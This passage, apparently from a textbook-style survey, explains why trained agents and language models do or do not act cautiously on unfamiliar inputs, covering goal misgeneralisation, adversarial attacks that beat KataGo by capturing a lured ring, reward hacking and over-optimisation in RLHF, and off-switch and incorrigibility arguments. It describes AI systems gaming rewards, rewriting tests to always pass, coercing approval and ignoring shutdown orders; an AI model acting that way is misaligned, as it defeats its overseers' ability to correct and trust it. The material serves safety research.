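The best constant guess is the single output that minimises the loss, the measure of error used in training, across all the training examples. With squared error, it is the average of the right answers. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, it is the frequency of each label, so a network trained on equal numbers of ten labels drifts towards 10% for each on inputs unlike its training data.

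The researchers tested this on eight image and text datasets, with three loss functions and several types of network. They measured how much a set of inputs differed from the training data by training another model to tell the two apart. The more easily that model could do so, the closer the tested networks' predictions generally came to the constant guess.

In Kang and colleagues' explanation, each layer of a network multiplies the incoming signal by its weights and adds a bias, a number that doesn't depend on the input. After training, the weights respond mainly to a few patterns that are common in the training data. A strange input matches those patterns poorly, so its signal weakens from layer to layer until the biases account for most of the output. In the networks they measured, the biases alone gave roughly the best constant guess. They also proved that the signal can easily collapse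 in this way in a simplified type of network. Their proof that the bias gives roughly the best constant guess requires a further condition, that the hardest training examples have about the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

This drift makes an agent cautious when the constant guess happens to favour the fallback. Kang and colleagues tried it on photographs of ten kinds of object, with a reward of +1 for the right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. (These are the payoffs that earlier gave a threshold of 80%.) A network predicted the reward for each of the eleven actions, and the agent took the action with the highest prediction. To an agent that can't see the picture, any label is worth

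$$0.1\times 1+0.9\times(-4)=-3.5$$

while abstaining is still worth 0. So as the predictions drift, the labels sink towards −3.5 and abstaining starts to look best. When the researchers added more and more noise to photographs of cars, the agent abstained more and more often. This is nearly the smudged-digit test for caution, and the agent passes it without any training on noisy pictures.

An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, however strange the pictures were. It learns the probability that each action is the right one, and for a training picture the right action is always its label, never abstaining. Its constant guess is therefore 10% for each label and zero for abstaining. Across four datasets, the two kinds of agent earned similar rewards on familiar pictures, but the reward predictor pulled further ahead as the pictures got stranger. This difference came from the loss function.

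An agent that has drifted all the way acts as if it can't see its input and knows only the averages from training. That is sensible if not seeing is the only problem, but snow also makes the road more dangerous, and averages from dry roads don't reflect that. A network that sets a car's speed directly may drift towards the average speed in its training data and settle on 60 km/h in a blizzard. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that this kind of failure can be more dangerous than a wildly wrong output, because a plausible middling value arouses less suspicion.

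The evidence about reinforcement learning is also indirect, because the agents in these experiments made single decisions using networks trained on labelled examples. Kang and colleagues leave multi-step tasks, and algorithms such as Q-learning and policy gradient, to later work.

### When the drift doesn't happen

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. In the first, they altered pictures of digits to mislead a classifier, creating what researchers call adversarial inputs. The altered pictures were further from the training data than the originals, but the predictions moved away from the constant guess. These pictures produced a stronger signal than normal inside the network, perhaps because the alterations aligned the signal with the patterns in the weights.

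The second exception involved no attacker. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs moved towards the constant guess when the researchers blurred the faces, but when they added speckled noise, its predictions moved away from that guess and became higher. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, the noise made the faces look very old to the network rather than unfamiliar.

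The finding also concerns inputs with many dimensions, such as pictures. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) proves that, for at least some training sets, a standard network of infinite width can give enormous predictions far from its training data. Adding a single layer normalisation layer, which rescales the signal, keeps the predictions bounded. But a bounded prediction can still be wrong, and the result does not show that it will be cautious.

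### Why the boot didn't trigger a request for help

Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained the digit reader's networks to predict rewards by minimising squared error, as Kang and colleagues did, and let the agent take the action with the highest prediction. The agent asked for help with under 2% of the pictures of clothes and about 1% of the pictures of letters. If its predictions had drifted all the way to the constant guess, it would always have asked, because asking for help gives more reward than a blind guess (0.25 against 0.1).

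They then built a method that asks much more often. It has the cumbersome name of *k*-of-*N* counterfactual regret minimisation, and its most careful version works like this:

1. Train 2,000 networks to predict the rewards for digits, each from different random starting weights and with the training pictures in a different order.
2. Draw 20 of these networks and use each one to estimate what the current policy would earn on the new pictures.
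3. Keep the network with the lowest estimate, and shift the policy a little towards the actions that this network rates more highly.
4. Repeat with another 20 networks, for 100 rounds in all.

The method draws *N* networks and plans against the worst *k* of them. With *k* = 1 and *N* = 20, it is close to planning for the worst case, and with *k* = *N*, it plans for the average.

The networks give similar reward estimates for digits because they all trained on digits. They also all estimate a reward of 0.25 for asking for help, whatever the picture. Mohammedalamen and colleagues explain that when an action's reward never varies, training tends to shrink the weights for that action towards zero and store the value in the bias. The networks' estimates differ for answering "6" to a picture of a boot, because nothing in training determined that reward. A policy that plans for the least favourable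 network therefore switches to asking for help, the one action whose estimated reward is the same across the networks.

The researchers ran the method both on each picture separately and on the whole collection together. The table gives the share of pictures on which the agent asked for help.

| Pictures | Ordinary network | Careful method, all pictures together | Careful method, one picture at a time |
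|---|---|---|---|
| New digits | Almost never | Almost never | 2% |
| Letters | About 1% | 6% | 68% |
| Clothes | Under 2% | 29% | 89% |

When the method treats each picture separately, it can pick the network with the lowest estimate for that boot. When it treats 10,000 pictures together, it has to pick one network with a low estimate for the whole collection. A network that gives a low estimate for one boot may give a high estimate for the next shirt, so much of the pessimism averages out. The 89% is therefore the result for an agent that faces a single crucial picture and can plan specially for it.

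Many of the remaining guesses on letters were reasonable. The agent mostly failed to ask when a letter looked like a digit, as o, s, i and z do.

### Caution without an obvious safe action

Another experiment, which has no help action, separates this method from the drift towards a constant guess. Guessing label *a* scores *a* + 1 if it is right and −(*a* + 2)/9 if it is wrong, so guessing "0" risks 0.22 to win 1, while guessing "9" risks 1.22 to win 10. A blind guess at any label scores −0.1 on average, so the drift gives no reason to prefer any label. The two most careful versions of the method still chose lower labels for clothes than the ordinary networks did, because they were responding to disagreement between the networks about the rewards, which a single average doesn't record.

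In another version, the picture included a signal showing whether help was available. The reward for asking was 0.05 if it was and −1.22 if it wasn't. When shown clothes, the careful agents asked far more often than the others if help was available. If it wasn't, they never asked and chose low labels instead.

The method also worked on a small driving task, in which a car moves along a two-lane road with a ditch on each side. The car earns 1 for each space it moves forward, loses 2 for each space in a ditch, and loses twice its speed if it hits an obstacle. Obstacles appeared only in the ditches during training, and the researchers then put them on the road. The ordinary policies almost always drove at full speed, because driving fast on the road had always increased their reward. The more careful policies drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles. Some of the reward networks predicted a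 penalty for hitting obstacles on the road too, and the method accounted for the possibility that those predictions were correct.

This method differs greatly from ordinary training on expected reward. The agent calculates a new policy for the unfamiliar pictures, using the networks' predictions in place of real rewards. For the driving task, it also needs an exact model of how each action moves the car. Each of the picture experiments took about 50 hours on a powerful graphics processor, mainly because of the 2,000 networks.

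The method also needs enough experience with familiar inputs. When the researchers added a little noise to the rewards and trained on 1% of the digits, planning for the worst case didn't make the agent ask for help more often, because the networks hadn't learned that asking reliably gives the same reward. With 10% of the digits, it did make the agent ask more often, and the increase was larger than with all of them.

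### Why did one agent abstain and the other guess?

Both experiments used reward predictors trained with squared error, and in both the best constant guess made the fallback the better choice. Only one agent became cautious. Neither paper compares the two results, so the explanations here are inferences from the experiments' designs.

The most likely reason is the size of the stakes. Suppose an agent predicts a reward of 1 for the right label on a familiar picture, and a strange picture moves its highest prediction part of the way towards the average reward of the constant guess. With payoffs of +1, −4 and 0, the agent abstains once that prediction falls below 0, which is 22% of the way from 1 to −3.5. The digit reader abstains only once its highest prediction falls below 0.25, which is 83% of the way from 1 to 0.1. If both predictions move halfway, the first falls to −1.25 and the agent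 abstains, while the second falls to 0.55 and the digit reader guesses.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues offer another reason for their result: the agent overlooks the help action if even one of the ten labels looks promising. This is the optimiser's curse from earlier, and it also depends on the stakes. Suppose the predictions have drifted all the way on average, but each label still has an independent random error with a standard deviation of a fifth of the range between the best and worst rewards. For the digit reader, the standard deviation is 0.2, and the chance that at least one label looks better than 0.25 is about 92%. With the larger penalty, the standard deviation is 1, and the chance that at least one looks better than 0 is about 0.2%. The photographs also had ten labels, so the number of labels can't explain the difference without the payoffs.

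The type of change may also matter. Noise gradually destroys the patterns that a network detects, whereas a picture of a boot has sharp edges that may resemble the strokes of a digit, so its signal may stay strong. The faces with speckled noise show that this can happen. It probably isn't specific to networks trained on digits, because Kang and colleagues saw the usual drift when they rotated digits from the same collection.

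One could test these explanations by showing the digit reader the same clothes with a penalty of 4 for a wrong label. If the stakes are the main reason, even an ordinary network should then abstain far more often.

### Questions that a language model can't answer

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, looked for a similar default in Llama 2 7B, a language model that is small and old by current standards. A language model first learns from a vast amount of text and then goes through finetuning, a shorter stage of training on particular tasks. Some finetuning questions are about things the model never learned. The researchers proposed that because the model can't find the right answers to these questions, it learns whatever blind guess does best across them, and later gives the same kind of response to other unfamiliar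 questions.

One experiment used PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train two models on multiple-choice questions with four answers and an option to abstain. A right answer earned 2 and a wrong one lost 3. Abstaining lost 3 for the first model and earned 0 for the second. A blind guess is worth 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. As the questions became less familiar, the first model guessed more often and the second abstained more often. The same happened with open-ended trivia questions. Both models still favoured the right answers to familiar questions.

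So training on expected reward produced caution here, and changing one payoff removed it. But these questions were closer to badly smudged digits than to the boot. They came from the same collection as the finetuning questions, many of which the model couldn't answer, so it had already lost reward for guessing.

A related experiment used supervised finetuning, in which the model learns to copy example answers instead of earning reward. One model was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it gave that answer more often as new questions became less familiar. Another model was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, but they were assigned to questions at random. It gave that answer at about the same rate whether or not a question was familiar, so it was timid rather than cautious by the earlier definition.

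Developers often train a reward model, a network that scores another model's answers, and it too can have a bad default for unfamiliar answers. When all the unfamiliar answers in the reward model's training data were correct, its scores for other unfamiliar answers drifted towards 1, even if those answers were false, and when they were all incorrect, the scores drifted towards 0. Kang and colleagues found that scores that were too high did more harm in later training than scores that were too low. If a reward model gives high scores to claims it can't assess, training on those scores doesn't teach the policy to withhold such claims.

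### Running past the coin

In the cases so far, the agent had a fallback it could take. In many tasks, a policy instead keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of it.

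Their best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training the coin was always at the far right, so "go to the coin" and "go to the right" had the same expected reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

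PPO trains two networks, a policy that acts and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic gave high values to states near the end wall, and a coin's presence made no discernible difference. The researchers then replaced the end wall with one the agent could pass through. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent went through all 114 times it reached the wall. PPO uses the critic only during training, so a fall in the critic's estimate doesn't make the finished policy stop or turn back.

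CoinRun is an imperfect test of caution because it has no help button or other safe way for the agent to decline to act. It does show that a policy doesn't necessarily hesitate in an unfamiliar layout. Drifting towards a constant guess wouldn't have helped, since an agent that can't see the screen would probably also do best by always moving right.

Performance with moved coins improved sharply when just 2% of the training levels had a coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But this fix requires designers to know which coincidence to remove from the training levels. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, keys open chests and only the chests earn reward. Agents trained where keys were scarce kept collecting keys they didn't need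 when keys were plentiful. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports similar hoarding in a version of the same game.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such behaviour is orderly across many agents. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, in one or two stages with different objects. They then ran each agent for 100 episodes in each of 276 mazes with new pairs of objects. Training did not determine which object the agent should choose, so its choices might have been erratic.

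The agents had fairly consistent preferences. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating, and used the scores to predict choices between pairs they had held back. They correctly predicted the more popular object 89.73% of the time. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second, even for features that the second goal didn't have. Shape generally mattered more than colour, but in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to find a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. Consistent behaviour within one set of agents therefore doesn't give a general rule about what another agent will pursue.

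The agents also had little reason to hold back in these mazes. Walking towards something was always better in training than standing still, because each step that didn't reach the goal carried a penalty of 0.1, and an agent that waited out all 200 steps lost 20.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

In Go, players place stones on a board to surround territory, and they can capture an opponent's stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their program won over 97% of its games even when KataGo ran at a setting far stronger than the best human players, although it loses to human amateurs. It wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring.

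KataGo contains a network that estimates its chance of winning, which is its expected reward. In the games it lost, this estimate was typically above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture. A player that really had a 99% chance of winning would have little reason to use a move to protect the ring, so KataGo's lack of caution followed from its false estimate.

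More search helped only partly. With 10 million steps of search per move, which can take over an hour, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo learned by playing against itself, and neither side ever tried to create positions with a threatened ring, so those positions had almost no weight in the sum over states. They aren't typical unfamiliar positions, though, because the attacking program had searched for a weakness, much as the adversarial pictures were designed to mislead a classifier.

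After KataGo's developer began 0.08% of its practice games from positions with such rings, later versions learned to defend well against the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attackers against the improved program. One won 56% of its games with a larger ring, even when KataGo used 65,536 steps of search per move. Another beat an improved version with a different trick, which made KataGo give away two stones for no benefit.

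Tseng and colleagues also put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo then trained against that attacker. Afterward, KataGo could usually beat all the earlier attackers if it had some time to search. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train KataGo, won 81% of its games against KataGo at 512 steps of search, again by capturing a ring. Changing the type of network didn't remove the weakness either, so they suspect it comes from training a program against a copy of itself. Human players find the rings in the different attacks much alike and about equally easy to defend.

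## What if the reward leaves out something that matters?

KataGo was rewarded for winning, which is what its developers wanted. It lost because it met positions unlike those in its practice games. An agent can also do harm in situations like those it trained on, if its reward omits something people care about.

### Why the agent has no reason to doubt its reward

In the earlier car example, the reward counts progress and collisions but not whether pedestrians feel safe. Suppose that leaving a pedestrian an extra metre of room lowers the reward for progress by 0.01. The designers would gladly accept a loss fifty times as large to make the pedestrian feel safe, but the reward doesn't include that feeling, so training will make the car pass at arm's length every time. Leaving something out of the reward gives it a weight of zero, so a policy that maximises the reward will give up any amount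 of it for a tiny gain in something the reward includes.

More driving won't give the car a reason to doubt its reward, because each close pass earns exactly what it expected. (A pessimistic agent trained on recordings of considerate drivers might keep its distance, but only because it copies them.)

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two problems that a faulty reward can cause. A negative side effect is damage to something the designers left out of the reward. Reward hacking is earning the reward in a way that defeats its purpose, as when a vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dust dumps out its dust to collect it again.

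### Does it help to give the agent several possible rewards?

One possible fix is to give the agent beliefs about which reward function the designers want, where *P*(*r*) is the probability it assigns to *r*. The agent then maximises its expected reward over both these beliefs and chance in the environment.

If the agent can learn nothing more about *r*, this changes very little. The previous section wrote expected reward as a sum over states, using *d*<sub>π</sub>(*s*), the share of its time that a policy spends in state *s*. With that formula the proof takes two lines:

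$$\begin{aligned}\sum_r P(r)\,J_r(\pi)&=\sum_r P(r)\,\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d_\pi(s)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)\\&=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d_\pi(s)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\bar r(s,a)=J_{\bar r}(\pi)\end{aligned}$$

Here *r̄*(*s*, *a*) is the average of the possible rewards, weighted by their probabilities. In the second line, we can move the average inside the sum because *d*<sub>π</sub> and π don't depend on which reward is the true one. The best policy under uncertainty about the reward is therefore the best policy for the single reward function *r̄*.

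Ramachandran and Amir proved this in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) for agents that infer a reward from an expert's behaviour, and used it to replace a difficult optimisation with an ordinary one. The result is also a reason to doubt that uncertainty about the reward will make an agent careful. The same simplification doesn't work for uncertainty about the environment, because ice on the road changes where the car ends up, and so changes *d*<sub>π</sub>.

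Suppose a robot reaches unfamiliar terrain and can either cross it or go round. Going round earns 0. The robot estimates a 90% chance that crossing is worth +1 and a 10% chance that it does damage worth −5. Crossing is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average, so the robot crosses. If the damage were worth −50 instead, crossing would be worth 0.9 − 5 = −4.1 on average, and the robot would go round.

The second robot is careful in a sense, because its beliefs include the full size of the possible disaster. But each robot would act the same way if it knew for certain what crossing was worth, 0.4 for the first and −4.1 for the second. Widening the range of possible rewards without changing their average would not affect what either robot does.

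Now suppose the robot can ask someone about the terrain and get a reliable answer, but asking reduces its reward by 0.2. If it asks, it crosses only if the answer is good, so its expected reward is 0.9 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.7.

| Possible damage | Cross | Go round | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.7 |
| −50 | −4.1 | 0 | 0.7 |

Asking is now best in both cases. The proof no longer applies, because the robot's route depends on the answer, and the answer depends on the true reward. This is the option value from the earlier section, except that the information comes from asking a person instead of waiting. When the possible damage is −5, the robot asks when it thinks the probability that the terrain is good is between 20% and 96%. It crosses if the probability is higher and goes round if it is lower.

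So a robot that maximises expected reward can be cautious about its own reward if it has both somebody to ask and suitable beliefs. Ordinary training doesn't supply those beliefs.

### Treating the reward as a clue

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design as a way to get such beliefs. The agent treats the reward its designers wrote as evidence of what they want, and takes into account the environment they had in mind when they wrote it.

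Let *r̃* be the proxy reward and *r*\* the true one. The method assumes that designers tend to choose proxies that work well in the training environment:

$$P(\tilde r\mid r^*)\propto \exp\big(\beta\,U(\tilde r, r^*)\big)$$

*U*(*r̃*, *r*\*) is the true reward an agent would earn in the training environment by following the proxy, and β is larger for more skilful designers. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible *r*\* given *r̃*.

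"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a designer who expects a robot to meet grass and dirt on the way to a target. Her reward favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. She doesn't think of lava, so the training map has none. A reward that penalises lava heavily and one that ignores it would produce the same behaviour on that map, so the reward she wrote is equally good evidence for both. The robot can infer that its reward is informative about grass but not about lava.

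The researchers tested this on small grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. Robots that used inverse reward design entered the lava much less often than robots that took the proxy literally. The method also worked when lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to another, a simple model of reward hacking.

In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers for each square instead of a terrain label, and it still avoided lava that the designer had forgotten. Both the literal robots and inverse reward design did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robots did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target. Sorting the terrain first also made it harder for inverse reward design to infer the possible rewards.

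But the beliefs alone would not have kept the robot out of the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain in an appendix that maximising expected reward would have ignored the uncertainty in those beliefs, which is the average-reward result again. If the robot thought lava was as likely to be worth +10 as −10, the average would be zero and it would treat lava as harmless ground. So they used a risk-averse planner, which draws a set of possible reward functions from the robot's beliefs and picks the path that does best under the worst of them. The careful version of the digit reader used a similar method.

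A worst-case planner can still miss rare disasters, because its caution depends partly on how many reward functions it draws. With 50 draws, a disaster with a 10% probability appears in the set 99.5% of the time. One with a 0.1% probability appears only about 5% of the time, so in most runs the planner doesn't account for it, however terrible it is.

It also needs a baseline. Suppose there are two possible reward functions. Route A is worth 3 under one and 5 under the other, while route B is worth 4 and 1. The worst case for A is 3 and the worst case for B is 1, so the planner takes A. Now measure both routes relative to B. Route A is worth −1 or 4, B is worth 0 either way, and the planner takes B. Nothing about the routes has changed. (An agent that maximised the average would prefer A by 1.5 both times.)

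Designers therefore choose the robot's fallback when they decide what counts as zero. If they use the starting position, the robot tends to stay put when it is unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got better results by using the average conditions of the training map, which makes the robot favour familiar ground.

The robot also avoids pleasant surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold, for the same reason it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer further questions would be the key to reducing this problem. The method also fails if the true reward isn't among those the robot considers possible.

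### Will an agent let people switch it off?

The best-known argument for uncertainty about the reward concerns a person who can stop the agent. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot with three choices. It can act at once, which is worth *U* to the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. The robot aims to maximise the human's benefit but is unsure what *U* is.

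If the human always allows good actions and stops bad ones, deferring is never worse than acting. It is strictly better if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. The advantage over the better of the other two choices is

$$\Delta=\min\big\{\Pr(U>0)\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid U>0],\;\Pr(U<0)\,\mathbb{E}[-U\mid U<0]\big\}$$

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant can book an expensive hotel for Alice, and it estimates that the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice agrees, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18 on average.

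Now suppose the assistant is surer that Alice will like the hotel, with values from −10 to 90. Booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. The difference is small, and Neth calculates that the assistant should book without asking if Alice's answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time. In the original example, the same calculation gives a limit of about 31%. The assistant defers more readily when it is less sure of Alice's preferences, so it passes the test for caution.

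This also means that the assistant defers less as it learns. Once it knows Alice's preferences, it learns nothing from her answers and has no reason to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that is certain of the human's preferences should defer only if the human never makes mistakes. They think not deferring is sometimes right, since a self-driving car shouldn't let a toddler travelling alone switch it off.

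If a robot's assumptions about how behaviour reveals preferences are faulty, more observation can make it confidently wrong about what people want. This is dangerous because it will then treat an order to stop as a human error. A robot that expects to learn more by watching people might even avoid being switched off while it does so. This wouldn't matter if the designers could write a learning rule that always reached the right answer, but then they would have much less need for an off switch.

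*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programming error puts a wrong sign in the robot's reward in one run in ten, turning a possible loss of 50 into a gain of 54. Half the time the loss is real, and the faulty robot then ignores the order to shut down and causes it. This lowers the average result by 2.5, which is more than the human can make up with any strategy. A robot hard-coded to obey the shutdown order could earn 0.9 on average, but the problem returned when the robot could avoid the place where the order applied.

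Deferring can be a mistake even when the human is perfectly rational. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the AI system each know something the other doesn't. A system that always waits for approval earns 1 on average, while the best joint strategy, in which the system sometimes acts without asking, earns 1.75.

Neth also objects that a risk-averse agent, which gives special weight to bad outcomes, may rationally refuse free information because it could be misleading. If so, adding risk aversion to make a robot avoid lava could weaken its reason to ask about the lava.

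### What happens when the reward is learned

Developers of language models rarely write the reward by hand. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Developers then train the language model to score highly on the reward model. This reward is a proxy, and people can study it by comparing it with human judgment.

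A reward model that fits the comparisons well can still be a poor target. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that developers estimate the reward from data and then optimise it, which can move the policy towards answers that score well but that people wouldn't value. These answers are typically repetitive, long-winded or stylistically exaggerated.

A simple example shows how a small flaw grows. Suppose a system writes *n* answers and returns the one with the highest score. The true values of ordinary answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model scores these answers perfectly. But one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that earns it a score of 10, although its true value is −5.

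| Answers compared | Average score of the chosen answer | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | −2.0 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | −5.0 |

The score keeps rising, but the true value rises at first and then falls well below where it started. A developer who looked only at the score would think the system was still improving. The fall comes from large errors that are too rare to matter until the system searches for high scores. If every score instead had a normally distributed error that varied as much as the true value, the true value would keep rising, half as much as the score, however many answers the system compared.

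Researchers call this over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues (2022) did the first scaling study of it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes how this kind of test uses a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment to check whether a policy trained on another reward model is really improving. The gold model is itself a network, so the test can miss faults that both reward models share.

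Over-optimisation is close to the opposite of caution. It is the optimiser's curse applied to the reward. A reward model is likely to make its worst errors on answers unlike the ones people compared to create its training data.

### Can several reward models keep each other honest?

A common remedy is to train several reward models and lower an answer's score when they disagree. Suppose four out of five models give an answer that uses the trick a score of 10, while the fifth gives it −5. All five give a good, honest answer 2.5. The trick answer's mean score is 7, so training a policy on the mean still favors it. Its lowest score is −5, so training on the lowest score favors the honest answer instead.

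Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the usual rules are all versions of one formula:

$$\tilde r=-\beta\,\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

The average is over the possible rewards for an answer, and a smaller β here means more pessimism. With β = 100, the trick scores 6.8, close to the mean. With β = 10, it scores 4.7, still above the honest answer. With β = 1, it scores −3.4, below the honest answer. As β approaches zero, the score approaches the worst possible reward. A third common rule, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, approximates the same formula.

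Training on the models' mean reward can still help, because averaging reduces errors that differ from model to model. But the average-reward result still applies, so the policy has no reason to avoid an answer just because the models disagree. Designers have to add pessimism to make it avoid such answers, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did in the lava example.

The evidence for pessimism is encouraging but uneven. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites experiments in which conservative ways of combining reward models substantially reduced over-optimisation, particularly when the human labels were noisy. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking with a method that discounts rewards when the value estimates in an ensemble differ or human annotators disagree. That figure is the best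 result across a set of simple decision tasks and simulated robots, and it is weak evidence about language models.

*UMM-RM* (2025) notes that ensembles often increase the computing resources needed to train or run the system. It describes versions that need fewer resources because the reward models share most of one network. It also reports a comparison in which giving each model its own small set of adjustments throughout the network worked better than giving each its own final layer.

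Sharing a network also makes an ensemble's members more likely to make the same errors, and the ensemble can only detect errors on which its members differ. Suppose each of five models has a 30% chance of failing to detect a trick. If their errors are independent, all five miss it 0.24% of the time. If they all make the same errors, they all miss it 30% of the time and never disagree. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* describes an experiment by Gleave and Irving (2022) in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual errors. Gleave and Irving thought this was partly because all the members came from the same language model.

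Pessimism doesn't require an ensemble. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises answers whose internal representation is far from what was typical before reinforcement learning began, and shows that this amounts to pessimism about uncertain rewards. Like conservative Q-learning, the method treats what is familiar as safe, so it would also penalise an unusually good answer and fail to penalise a bad habit the model already had.

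None of these methods deals with an omission that all the human judges share. If the judges can't tell that a piece of code is insecure, their comparisons won't penalise it, and every reward model trained on those comparisons may confidently give it a high score. Disagreement between the reward models measures how well the comparisons determine the reward, which is a form of model uncertainty, but not whether the comparisons captured what matters.

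### Can an agent fit its reward too well?

Byrnes, in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, argues that better training makes the problem worse. He considers a hypothetical future AI that would learn and plan somewhat as a human brain does. One part would learn how the world works, and another would learn which plans are worth pursuing by adjusting its estimates to match the rewards it receives. The longer the second part runs, the more closely its estimates follow the reward function, including its mistakes. If the reward depends on human approval, a capable agent may discover that it can force people to approve.

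His later post, *Reward Function Design*, gives a milder example. A program that earns points when its code passes a set of tests can replace them with tests that always pass.

One response is to stop adjusting the agent's goals before they fit the reward too closely. Byrnes thinks this could help but would bring back the problem of the agent that ran past the coin, whose goal matched the reward in training but not afterward. An agent with a rough idea of "human flourishing" would have to apply it to situations nobody had imagined. He suggests the agent might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. Doing nothing would be cautious, but he expects such an agent would lose out to less cautious ones.

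He also doubts that the usual methods for preventing overfitting would work, because they favour simple rules and the intended rule may not be the simplest. "Don't mislead people" is no simpler than "don't get caught misleading people", and he thinks an agent would learn the latter first, since people react when they catch it. He thinks stopping the adjustments only in some situations is more promising. In his account, people learn compassion when others are present and don't unlearn it when they are alone.

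Several readers disagreed with parts of this. One replied that models such as Claude Opus already reason well about somewhat unfamiliar moral questions, using intuitions from human writing and later training. Byrnes accepted that current language models are basically fine, and attributed this mostly to their imitation of human text. He expects future systems to be shaped more by reinforcement learning and less by imitation.

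Another reader questioned the idea of fitting the reward too much or too little, because it suggests a safe middle, even though an agent could have both problems at once. A third argued that upbringing matters as much as reward, and that developers should teach an AI system over time as parents teach children. Byrnes agreed that the training environment matters, but said that no environment could make up for a bad enough reward function. He added that an agent that keeps learning after its release will eventually learn from the real world, which its developers can't control.

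Byrnes's argument is a forecast about systems that don't exist yet, and he offers no experiment to support it. He also says it is largely separate from the standard safeguard in RLHF, a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour. That penalty limits what the system does, while he is concerned with what it would pursue if it could find new ways to act. The table of answers and scores supports a narrower version of his point, that a reward with a rare flaw can guide a weak search well but be harmful for a strong one.

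## Does reinforcement learning make language models readier to say they do not know?

A reward model can be wrong because it only predicts what people would think of an answer. In mathematics, programming and many factual quizzes, developers can check the answer directly. They give a language model a problem with a known solution, and a program compares the model's final answer with that solution. The reward is usually 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and use it to train reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

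This reward also doesn't distinguish "I don't know" from a confident wrong answer, a difference people care about. Both earn 0 because neither matches the solution.

### Why guessing always pays

With these payoffs, the threshold for answering is zero, as it was for the digit reader that earned nothing by asking for help. Even a model with a 2% chance of being right should therefore guess.

The training algorithm compares attempts at the same problem. A correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, so "I don't know" can never earn more than the average. Suppose a model makes sixteen attempts, says "I don't know" in eight of them and guesses in the other eight, once correctly. The average reward is 1/16, so the algorithm makes the correct guess more likely and everything else, including "I don't know", less likely. If every guess is wrong, all sixteen attempts earn 0 and there is no difference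 in reward to learn from.

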